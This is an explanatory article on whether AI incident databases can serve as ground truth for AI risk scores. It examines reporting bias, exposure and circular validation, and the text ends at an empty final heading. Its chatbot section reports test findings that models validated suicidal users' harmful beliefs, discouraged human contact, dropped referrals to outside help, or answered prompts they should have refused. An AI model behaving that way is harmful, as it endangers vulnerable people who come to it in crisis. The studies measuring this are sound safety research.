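# Incident reports as ground truth for AI risk scores

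## AI incident records, risk scores and ground truth

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused or contributed to harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian and a fraudster cloning a relative's voice to trick someone out of their savings. Several public databases together hold many thousands of incident records. Regulators, companies and researchers have also produced many risk scores for AI. A risk score is a number, tier or rank meant to express the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system or a type of failure.

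It is unclear whether incident databases can be used to check AI risk scores. The comparison seems natural because the scores are claims about harm and the databases record harm. If a scheme ranks voice-cloning fraud above biased hiring software, for example, we would expect to be able to test that ranking against the records.

### Risk and the forms a score takes

Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. A failure that costs $1,000 and happens once in 100 uses has an expected loss of $10 per use, and so does a failure that costs $1 million and happens once in 100,000 uses. Although the risk is the same, an incident database would have far more records of the first failure, because over 100,000 uses it should happen about 1,000 times and the second about once.

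People who score AI systems seldom have measured quantities to multiply, so they tend to work from judgments of likelihood and severity. The result usually takes one of three forms:

- A composite number merges several ratings into one figure. The best-known model comes from software security, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10.
- A ranked list puts types of harm in order, often by pooling the opinions of a panel of experts. It gives the order but not necessarily the distance between one item and the next.
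- A legal tier is a category with duties attached. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has tiers that run from minimal to unacceptable risk. It bans uses in the top tier and puts obligations on the providers of "high-risk" systems.

### What ground truth means

Ground truth is a record that people trust enough to check a measurement against. Rain gauge readings are one example from weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and the gauge shows that about 70 of them were wet, the forecaster's probabilities were good.

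We can check a rain forecast against a gauge because the gauge sits in the place the forecast covers, records wet and dry days whether or not anyone is interested, and measures rainfall that the forecast can't affect. AI has no equivalent instrument. Its incident records come from volunteers, editors, news feeds and language models, and how far those records can serve as ground truth depends a good deal on how these people and systems work.

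### How the databases find and label incidents

Work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) began in late 2018. Its founder, Sean McGregor (2026), names aviation as a model in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* because the industry became safe by archiving and studying its failures. US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents, but AI companies had no such duty, so AIID started with events covered by the popular or research press. According to AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant carried out the first round by drawing key words from an existing set of links, running Google searches and reading the promising links in the first three pages of results. AIID therefore asks users to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all incidents known to have occurred across the industry.

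Volunteers now submit the new material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in an article they happened to read, though some set up keyword alerts or actively search for incidents.

An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions:

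1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

To judge causation, the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Benchmark failures, forecasts, outages that only annoyed people and vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited normally fall outside the scope. Reports of such vulnerabilities piled up in the review queue during the first two years of the AI Incident Database (AIID), and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) put them in a separate category, the "issue". The AIID describes its admission criteria as adaptive, and its editors apply a growing set of rules.

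The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives each event one record, however many articles cover it, and adds later articles to that record as further reports. In Incident 1695, a typical record, an AI medical scribe, a program that writes up doctors' appointments, reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's file. AIID's editors record public allegations and do not rule on whether each one is true. In September 2026 the numbering on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1,697. This only approximates the number of incidents, because editors sometimes merge records and retire a number.

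The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that develops policy standards for its mostly wealthy member states. AIM uses language models for most of the decisions that people make at AIID. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". AIM takes the events tagged as AI-related, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of an event's articles get a different label from the event, the event takes that label. Another model reads three articles per event and writes the title,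 the summary and the labels for harm type, severity, country and affected groups. It also decides whether the event matches one of the ten most similar existing entries.

The OECD's description gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards this process adds each day, 10 and 30. On 12 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries. Earlier in the year Mengesha and colleagues had counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. If the proportions have stayed the same, more than a third of the entries are hazards, which describe harm that had not happened.

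AIM is thus roughly eleven times the size of AIID, and hazards explain only part of the gap. AIM attaches articles to an event for four days and may record later coverage as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about one incident often come out months or even years apart. AIM's models also apply a looser definition of an event than AIID's editors do. In November 2026, AIM's listed incidents included a survey which found that employers had asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to come back. Its listed hazards included a German official's warning that AI might eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. AIID's guide would classify the survey as an issue at most, and it normally excludes forecasts.

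The third large collection is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and AIAAIC describes it as an independent, public-interest initiative. People curate it by hand from public sources, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), and members of the public can submit cases. Entries carry labels for location, industry, technology, type of system and transparency problem, among others. An older description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, puts it at more than 1,000 entries. Because the repository includes controversies, it can list a public dispute over a system, whereas AIID's editors would ask for an event with a harmed party.

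AIID hosts several labelling schemes of its own, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The MIT AI Incident Tracker comes closest. It uses a language model to label AIID's reports rather than collecting incidents itself, and it covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists five sets of labels: the severity of the harm, the cause, the broad domain of risk, a narrower subdomain, and the tier the system would fall into under the EU AI Act. The model also stores a short reason for each choice, so that a reviewer can trace mistakes.

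The last of those labels pairs each incident record with a risk score, in this case a risk tier under the Act. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the tracker places 5% of reported incidents in the unacceptable tier and 26% in the high-risk tier. Although most incidents therefore fall outside the top two tiers, these percentages are a weak test of the Act, because the model picks the tier after reading an account of the harm, whereas a regulator or a company has to pick it before any harm occurs.

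### One near miss under three definitions

The databases differ most sharply on near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A case from AIID's guide illustrates the difference. Scammers clone a voice and persuade someone to send them money, but a bank employee stops the victim just before the transfer.

This case is an incident under AIID's definition, which covers an "alleged harm or near harm event". Atherton and McGregor would admit it as long as the sources document both the scam and the intervention. The OECD defines an incident by actual harm. Nobody lost any money, so unless the victim's distress counts as an injury to health, the event is a hazard, the term that the OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves for potential harm. It could still appear in AIM, but a researcher who filtered AIM for incidents would not see it. AIAAIC's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues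 quote it, covers an event that "causes or potentially causes harm", which seems to include the case. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends mainly on actual harm and excludes near misses.

Even within one database, small details can change whether an event counts as a near harm. AIID's editors count it as one if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because they want something outside the system to have prevented the injury. This rule is reasonable for an archive of harm, but it makes the records harder to use for testing a risk score, because a system with good built-in safeguards would leave the same empty record as one that never malfunctions.

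Sources often give too little detail to tell whether an incident caused harm or was a near miss. In one early set of 100 labelled records in the AI Incident Database, 41 are marked "harm caused", 15 are marked "near miss", and the other 44 are unclear or unknown.

The Agent Incident Registry shows how much these choices can change a headline figure. It is a newer and narrower catalogue of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. Kumar and colleagues recorded whether each of its 487 entries involved a real consequence for a real party, and 184 (38%) did. But 199 of the entries are weaknesses that researchers or vendors had responsibly disclosed, and only 2 of those involved realised harm. Excluding those 199 entries raises the share to 63%, with no change in how any agent behaved. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against reading such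 shares as the risk of deploying an agent.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They counted near misses as incidents for their own purposes.

### Who wants an answer

Regulators have a stake in this because if a legal tier is wrong, the heaviest duties fall on the wrong systems. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety. Those in government wanted better figures, and Mengesha and colleagues concluded that even a lower bound on how often incidents occur would help with official risk assessments. An EU policy adviser wanted a central source on how risks change, to support updates to the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act.

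To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss in money, which is likelihood times severity. Car insurers can estimate both from decades of claims, but there is little comparable history for AI. Financial-services staff in the same consultations thought that trend data, where it exists, could inform underwriting, and Wei and Heim also list insurance among the uses of incident reports. In a related survey of 44 people, 28 gave the highest mark to the need for better ways of estimating how severe different types of incident are. Most respondents need to follow AI risk for their jobs, so they were likely to rate this need highly.

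Developers could use a sound risk score to decide which failures to fix first. They are also best placed to check a score, because they hold the usage logs, complaints and bug reports. McGregor urges companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. Few companies share their incidents, he explains, because a written record of harm may have to be handed over in a lawsuit. The companies that understand their failures best therefore have good reason not to write them down. McGregor writes that, after eight years, companies and governments have not pooled their incident data with AIID's in the way he had hoped.

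## What a valid test of a risk score requires

Developers may only need a risk score to rank failures correctly, whereas insurers also need to know how often each harm will happen. The right test therefore depends on whether the score is meant only to rank failures or also to estimate how often harms will happen.

### Order, probability and meaning

The most modest claim one can make for a risk score is that it ranks cases in the right order, with the more harmful above the less harmful. This ability is called discrimination. One way to measure it is to take every pair of cases that differ in harm and count how often the score ranks the more harmful one higher. A perfect score does so for every pair, and random guessing does so for about half. Anyone who publishes a ranked list, such as the nonprofit OWASP with its top-ten lists of security risks, claims only that the order is right.

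Some scores also include probabilities. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match the frequencies observed later. A score can have excellent discrimination but very poor calibration. In the invented example below, each system has 1,000 uses and every harm is known.

| System | Stated chance of harm per use | Harms expected | Harms observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation app | 1% | 10 | 1 |
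| Customer-service chatbot | 5% | 50 | 2 |
| CV-screening tool | 10% | 100 | 8 |
| Medical scribe | 20% | 200 | 15 |
| All four | | 360 | 26 |

The score ranks all four systems correctly, so a developer could use it to decide what to fix first. But it predicts 360 harms and only 26 happen, so an insurer who relied on it would charge about fourteen times too much. Conversely, a score that gave every system a 0.65% chance of harm would predict the total exactly but wouldn't show which system was worst.

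Many AI risk scores don't include a probability, so they can't be tested for calibration. No frequency of harm corresponds to "7.5 out of 10" or to "high-risk".

A risk score has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which has to be defined before the score can be tested. "Harm" might mean deaths, money lost or the number of people affected, and a score could rank incidents well by money lost but badly by injuries.

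The records can also fail to match the definition. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of one incident at a time, in 13 categories of harm, so it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses from automation. If a score ranks job losses near the top, their absence from the tracker is not evidence against the score.

### Five premises

Suppose that a scheme gives system A a higher score than system B, and that a database holds more incidents involving A. To conclude that the score is right, we have to accept five premises:

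1. We know the exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could occur.
2. We know the reporting probability, which is the chance that a harm ends up in the database, or we at least know that it is equal for A and B.
3. The severity ratings are sound.
4. Different coders would give the same incident the same labels.
5. The records are independent of the score.

Exposure and reporting probability matter because a database counts records, whereas most scores are about rates of harm. The two are related as follows:

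expected number of records = exposure × harms per use × reporting probability

Suppose systems A and B are each used a million times, and A causes 40 harms while B causes 10. If half of all harms reach the database, it will hold about 20 records for A and 5 for B, which is the right order. But if B's harms make better news stories, so that half of them reach the database and only 5% of A's do, it will hold 2 records for A and 5 for B, and B will wrongly rank as more harmful.

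We can test the ordering without knowing either reporting probability, if we know the two aren't too far apart. With equal exposure, A stays ahead as long as B's harms are less than four times as likely as A's to be in the database. Testing calibration takes much more information, because getting from 2 records back to 40 harms in a million uses requires the actual exposure and reporting probability. An error in either carries over in full to the estimated rate of harm. If we think reporting is twice as complete as it is, our estimate will be half the true rate.

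Most risk scores combine how often a system causes harm with how severe the harm is, so testing them requires severity ratings. A score that only ranks systems by how often they cause harm can be tested without them. If system A has more incidents than system B at every level of severity, ranking the two only requires the levels to be in the right order. But if A causes more minor injuries and B causes more deaths, someone has to decide how many minor injuries are as bad as one death. A score that gives the probability of "serious" harm requires a fixed line between serious and minor harm, and one that gives an expected loss requires severity to be measured in money.

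Disagreement between coders can damage all three claims. Random mistakes tend to blur real differences, so a good score may look mediocre. Consistent mistakes are worse for calibration, because putting an incident in the wrong category changes the frequency of two categories. Construct validity depends most on severity ratings and agreement between coders, because they determine what the records measure. Exposure and reporting probability also matter when the quantity to be measured is a rate.

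All three claims require the incident records to be independent of the score. That independence fails if people use the records to build the score, or if the score influences which records exist. For example, if a law required incident reports only for systems in its high-risk tier, that tier would accumulate more records even if its systems were no more dangerous than the rest.

Poor exposure data or biased reporting can make a score look better or worse than it is. A different problem arises when the score and the incident records are not independent. They may then agree whether or not the score is accurate, so their agreement is not evidence of its accuracy.

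### Incident counts as ingredients

Anyone building a risk score can easily break the independence premise by accident, because incident databases are a convenient source of data. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI failures into 29 types and scores each one for likelihood and impact. The likelihood score, from 0 to 5, is based on the type's rank by number of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The impact score, from 1 to 5, reflects the kind of damage the type does.

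Multiplying the two gives a figure of up to 25, which a formula converts to a value between 0 and 1:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact / 25)

This value makes up 35% of the final score. The other 65% comes from five ratings of the setting, such as how exposed the system is and how much risk remains with its safeguards in place.

In the main scorecard, all 29 types have the same setting, a general-purpose tool such as a chatbot. The five ratings therefore add the same 0.4375 to every score, and all the differences come from likelihood and impact. "Discriminatory outcomes", with 57 incidents, has the top score of 0.770. "Feedback loop abuse", which includes recommender systems that trap people in echo chambers, has an impact of 4 out of 5 but only 3 incidents, so its likelihood is 0. Because likelihood is multiplied by impact, the product is also 0, and the type ties for last place at 0.438.

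Three incidents might mean that such feedback loops are rare, or that they seldom produce an event a journalist can write about. Seven more news stories could move feedback loop abuse from the "low" tier to the "moderate" one, because types with 10 incidents have a likelihood of 1, which would raise its score to about 0.57.

Checking these scores against AIID would show that the failure types with high likelihoods have the most incidents, because the likelihoods are derived from AIID's incident counts. The result would be the same even if AIID's contributors had missed nine-tenths of some kinds of harm.

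The impact ratings don't solve the problem. Muhammad and colleagues adjust them using the MIT tracker and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and argue that combining these with AIID reduces the bias of any one dataset. But the tracker is a relabelled version of AIID, so two of the three sources contain the same incidents. Muhammad and colleagues also describe sorting more than 1,200 incidents, but the counts they list for the 29 types add up to 624. They do acknowledge that incidents are underreported and that the databases cover countries and sectors unevenly.

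The paper tests its scores with a simulation that varies the inputs at random, by up to 10% for likelihood and impact, and recalculates the score 1,000 times. The median for discriminatory outcomes is 0.769, against an original score of 0.770, and the paper takes such results as confirmation that the baseline is stable. The score is stable in the sense that small changes to the inputs make small changes to the output, but we should expect a median close to the original score when the changes are small and balanced. A likelihood of 0 also stays at 0 in every run. The simulation's percentiles describe only the spread of the simulated scores, although they look like probabilities of harm.

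### One quantity on two scales

A score can also fail the independence premise because of how it is calculated. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric, AIH, for deciding which types of harm are most urgent. It uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, each of which records a type of harm and the group that suffered it. It orders nine groups by severity, from 1 (artists and content creators) to 9 (the general public). A type of harm gets a high AIH if it falls mainly on groups near the top of that order. Political and economic harm has the highest AIH, 0.85, and financial and business harm has the lowest, 0.51.

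To validate AIH, they compare it with the Criticality Index (CI), a measure from research on cyber risk, which they calculate from the same annotations and the same order of groups. The two agree closely. They write that a strong correlation "confirms that our method faithfully captures ordinal concentration of harms". Yet they also show that the two measures are related by a fixed formula, where M is the number of groups:

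AIH = CI × (M − 1)/M + 1/(2M)

CI and AIH are both the average severity rank of the groups harmed, expressed on different scales. With nine groups, AIH equals CI × 8/9 + 1/18. Political and economic harm, for example, has an average rank of about 8.1 out of 9, which gives a CI of 0.89 and an AIH of 0.85. Apart from rounding, the two measures must correlate perfectly even if the annotations are nonsense, so the correlation can't validate either one.

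The paper's other checks are more informative, but they test stability. Vei and colleagues swap neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times, and the resulting rankings of harm types still have correlations of at least 0.97. Deleting 80% of the annotations at random also leaves the top and bottom categories in place. But when Vei and colleagues allow any order of groups, the AIH of political and economic harm can be anything from 0.13 to 0.86. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the order they chose, which they describe as illustrative.

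That order also creates a construct validity problem. It ranks severity by the group affected rather than by what happened to them, so a worker's death counts as 5 and a nuisance to the general public counts as 9. Users can substitute their own order or apply AIH to severity ratings of incidents instead. Either change would alter what AIH measures, but the comparison with CI still would not be a test.

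### A ranking that rises as harm disappears

AIH can handle only one set of severity ratings at a time. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses Lorenz zonoids to combine several. Economists use the Gini index to describe how unevenly a country's income is spread, and a Lorenz zonoid is a geometric shape that extends this idea to several quantities at once.

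The index uses 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker, which has separate severity ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the classifier inferred. For each of ten types of harm, it counts the incidents at each of five severity levels, once for each set of ratings, and measures how unevenly they are spread across the levels. Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461, and malicious content scores lowest, at 0.359.

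Environmental harm comes first because the tracker contains hardly any of it, which is a strange result. An incident is rated "negligible" for a type of harm even if nobody reported harm of that type, and MIT notes that only one incident has a higher rating for direct environmental damage. Nearly all the incidents therefore have the lowest rating, which is about as uneven as a distribution can be. If every incident were negligible on all three sets of ratings, the index would be 0.462. The calculation does not use the order of the severity levels, so the index would be just as high if every incident were catastrophic.

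Environmental harm ranks last when Giudici and colleagues calculate AIH from the same tracker ratings. A second version of their new index, based on volume, ranks the ten types of harm in exactly the reverse of their AIH order for direct harm. They say such differences arise because AIH is calculated separately for each set of ratings, while the new index combines them. That can't be the main reason, since environmental harm has the lowest AIH on all three sets.

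They warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, and they recommend using the index alongside other evidence. But they also suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when people set priorities, which is hard to justify for a measure that rises as recorded harm disappears. They don't compare the index with an outside record, and even a perfectly independent record would not help much until it was clear what the index was supposed to predict.

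### Severity and the cost of 87 incidents

Financial cost is a more promising measure to test scores against, because it can come from outside the scoring process. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) compares predicted severity with cost in 87 AIID cases. The predictions come from a graph neural network, a model that learns from items and the links between them. Its graph has 57,812 items, including known software flaws, the products they affect, online discussions of the flaws and attack techniques. The model uses this graph to predict a severity between 0 and 1 for each flaw.

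The reported rank correlation between severity and cost is 0.58, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. If the costs came from court settlements or insurance payouts, this would be evidence that the severity scores discriminate between more and less costly cases, though not that they are calibrated. With only 87 cases, sampling error alone would leave a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

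When presenting the test, Foundjem and colleagues describe the costs as "incident-cost annotations available for 87 cases" but do not explain who made them, how, or in what currency. It is also unclear how an AIID case received a predicted severity, since incidents are not among the seven kinds of item in the graph, and which 87 cases were used. For another part of the study, the researchers searched AIID for attacks, found 254, and narrowed them to 12 distinct incidents that matched known attack techniques.

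The results also include a puzzling figure of 0.78 for the overlap between the ten cases with the highest predicted severity and the ten with the highest cost. The paper defines this overlap as the number of shared cases divided by ten, so it could be 0.7 or 0.8 but not 0.78.

An annotator may have estimated the costs from an account of how bad the attack was. If so, the correlation of 0.58 might show only that the annotator and the model responded to similar descriptions. AIID is also one of the sources that Foundjem and colleagues feed into their monitoring system, so the cases may not have been new to it. Until someone can trace where the costs came from, the result is weak evidence that the score ranks incidents correctly.

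The same paper reports a correlation of 0.63 with the base score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and treats this as a second external check. But the correlation measures how well the model learned its training target, a mixture of 50% base score, 30% exploitability and 20% impact. The base score is itself calculated from exploitability and impact.

In a two-week trial with 16 security analysts, 412 alerts were sorted into three queues by predicted severity. The average time before an analyst first acted fell from 37 minutes to 28. Response time is a more independent outcome than another severity rating, and the drop suggests that the score is useful at work. It doesn't show that the alerts at the front of the queue were the most harmful.

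### Later incidents and separate sources

The standard way to avoid circularity is to test a score on data that wasn't used to build it. A researcher could calculate the CORTEX likelihoods from incidents up to the end of 2024, freeze them, and compare them with incidents from 2025 onwards. The cut-off should go by the date an incident happened, since editors may add old incidents years later. The people coding the new incidents shouldn't see the scores.

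A good test would also compare the score with a simple baseline, the raw incident counts up to 2024. If the counts predict later incidents just as well, the impact ratings and weights do not improve the forecast.

This kind of test would catch a failure type that scored highly because of a chance cluster of incidents, but not a lasting bias in what people report. If voice-cloning fraud and faulty CV-screening software each harm 1,000 people a year, and journalists cover 10% of the fraud cases and 1% of the CV-screening cases, the database gains 100 fraud records and 10 CV-screening records every year. A score that rates fraud as ten times as likely will match both this year's records and next year's because it predicts news coverage, even though both failures harm the same number of people.

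A separate database helps only if it finds incidents in a different way. AIID and AIM have different staff and methods, but both depend mainly on news articles, so fraud would lead by about ten to one in each. The MIT tracker would seem to confirm this a third time, but it uses the same AIID reports, and MIT warns of sampling bias because people submit those reports voluntarily.

A source with a different bias would be more useful. Vei and colleagues discuss one candidate, George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation, which collects lawsuits. It will miss harms whose victims can't identify a defendant or can't afford a lawyer, but it doesn't depend on whether an editor finds a story interesting. If a ranking held up in both news reports and lawsuits, media bias alone would be a less convincing explanation for it. The two sources are not fully independent, though, because lawsuits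 make news and coverage can lead other victims to sue.

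## Incident counts, exposure and the absence of incidents

The number of incidents added to a database can rise without the systems involved becoming more dangerous. In the formula for the expected number of records, a rise in exposure or reporting probability raises the count just as a rise in harms per use does. Suppose a database gains 100 chatbot incidents in one year and 200 in the next. People may have held twice as many conversations, each conversation may have become twice as likely to cause harm, or journalists may have covered twice as large a share of the harms. Only the second explanation would mean that chatbots had become riskier to use. The count can also double while the risk falls. If people held three times as many conversations and journalists covered the same share of harms, a doubled count would mean that the average conversation had become a third less likely to cause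 harm.

To tell these explanations apart, we need a measure of exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats that measure as part of what is being evaluated, because the meaning of the rate depends on it. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Scoring the risk per user therefore requires different exposure data from scoring the risk per message.

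Companies publish few usage figures, so researchers often estimate usage from other data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the spread of deepfake software from the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that open-source projects receive on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure interest among programmers, which may not follow the number of deepfakes people make. The paper also corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search interest to help separate changes in risk from changes in public attention.

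### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues make the fullest attempt to separate exposure from harm using public data. They begin with a "monitoring question" that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. One of their questions concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations per year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them.

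They compare 2024 with 2025 in three steps:

1. From ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic, they estimate that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every chatbot gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
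3. From OpenAI's test results, they assume that chatbots gave undesired responses in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That makes about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7.) Mengesha and colleagues call rising exposure with falling harm per exposure "Mitigating", a label that applies here even though the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

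The probabilities are 58.6% for "Mitigating", 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating". They come from a simulation that draws the harm and exposure totals at random around their estimates, assuming that each harm total is probably right to within a factor of 2 and each exposure total to within a factor of 1.5. Harm per conversation should then fall in about 82% of draws and rise in about 14%. To reflect doubt about the direction, the method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and divides the remaining 68% or so between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in proportion to their draws. The 58.6% is therefore deliberately cautious, well below the simulation's own probability of about 82% that chatbots became safer per conversation.

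The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm totals were calculated from the exposure totals. If the user numbers or the 0.15% are wrong, both totals are wrong by the same factor, so harm per conversation does not change. It is 0.60 for 2024 and 0.33 for 2025. These figures are the assumed shares of undesired responses, averaged over each year, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results.

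### One company's figures for every chatbot

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that applying OpenAI's figures to other chatbots may hide differences between them. Later tests suggest that these differences are large. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations between simulated users in a suicidal crisis and publicly available chatbots. They measured the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging human contact. The rates were 58–95% for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, 65–100% for xAI's Grok 4.3, 28–43% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10–23% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. An OpenAI model graded the conversations, so OpenAI's good result calls for some caution.

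The ranking may also depend on what "fail to discourage" means. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies. All of them recommended outside help when a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The user then refused the help up to ten times, and the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending it ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On this measure Claude looks worst and Gemini best, roughly the reverse of their order in the other study, although the two studies tested different versions. But the Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked once the user had changed the subject, so it isn't obvious which behaviour should count as the failure.

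Newer models are not reliably better either. In all five pairs of consecutive versions that Nepal and colleagues compared, the newer one gave up sooner. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a paper centred on a competing mental-health product called Ash, found harmful responses to 12% of self-harm prompts for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic, however, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Opus 4.5 in 86%. Opus 4.5's failure rate also depended on the test, at 14% in those conversations and 1.4% on single messages involving clear risk.

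Differences between companies could change the size of the fall in harm per conversation, but they are unlikely to have reversed it. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Suppose that self-harm conversations were divided in the same way and that every other chatbot failed in all of its share, in both years. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, from 68% to 60%. The trend would have reversed only if the other chatbots had become much worse during 2025.

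A more serious problem is that OpenAI's test results don't describe ordinary use of ChatGPT. OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad responses and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million could therefore be far too high. There is better evidence that responses improved. Clinicians who reviewed responses to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 model than from the older GPT-4o. But Mengesha and colleagues assume a larger reduction of 87%, from 60% to 8%. If we apply the clinicians' figure from October onward and assume no improvement before then, harm per conversation in 2025 is about 0.8 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56.

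Deliberate attacks are harder to analyse because attackers don't report their failed attempts, so nobody knows the exposure. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give a trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Their main source, Verizon's annual survey of data breaches, shows breaches at large firms falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole sector rose by about 40%. They attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data.

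### What counts as one incident

To use the formula for expected records, we also have to know what we are counting. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find AI Incident Database (AIID) records that matched their self-harm question and to estimate the number of harms in each. They also searched the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Depending on the unit counted, the same harm grew by a factor of between 1.7 and 55,000.

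| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms described in those AIID records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000–55,000 times |
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Only six of the 12 AIID records for 2025 describe individual people. Three report safety tests, and three are composite records, which each cover a pattern of events. Two of the composites account for almost all of the increase in harms. One is about chatbot characters that seem designed to promote harm, and the other about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

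OpenAI's statement is a poor basis for counting harms, because a user with suicidal thoughts was exposed to the risk of a bad response but did not necessarily receive one. Mengesha and colleagues treat the database totals as a lower bound and note that they point in the same direction as the main estimate. But the main estimate uses the same OpenAI statement, so the agreement adds little evidence. Their procedure also requires at least three matching records in each period to report a trend, and AIID had only two for 2024.

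Counting each record as one incident would avoid the huge totals, but it would give a single death the same weight as a pattern affecting thousands of people. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its figures count reported incidents, not distinct failures. It also notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event, so incident records easily miss them, just as they miss job losses.

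The definition of failure can also change a ranking in laboratory tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of queries. In its tests, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of responses and Gemma in almost none, but Gemma was much more likely to answer prompts it should have refused, which it did 14.14% of the time. Which model has more expected incidents therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as an incident.

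### Incidents and usage across frontier AI

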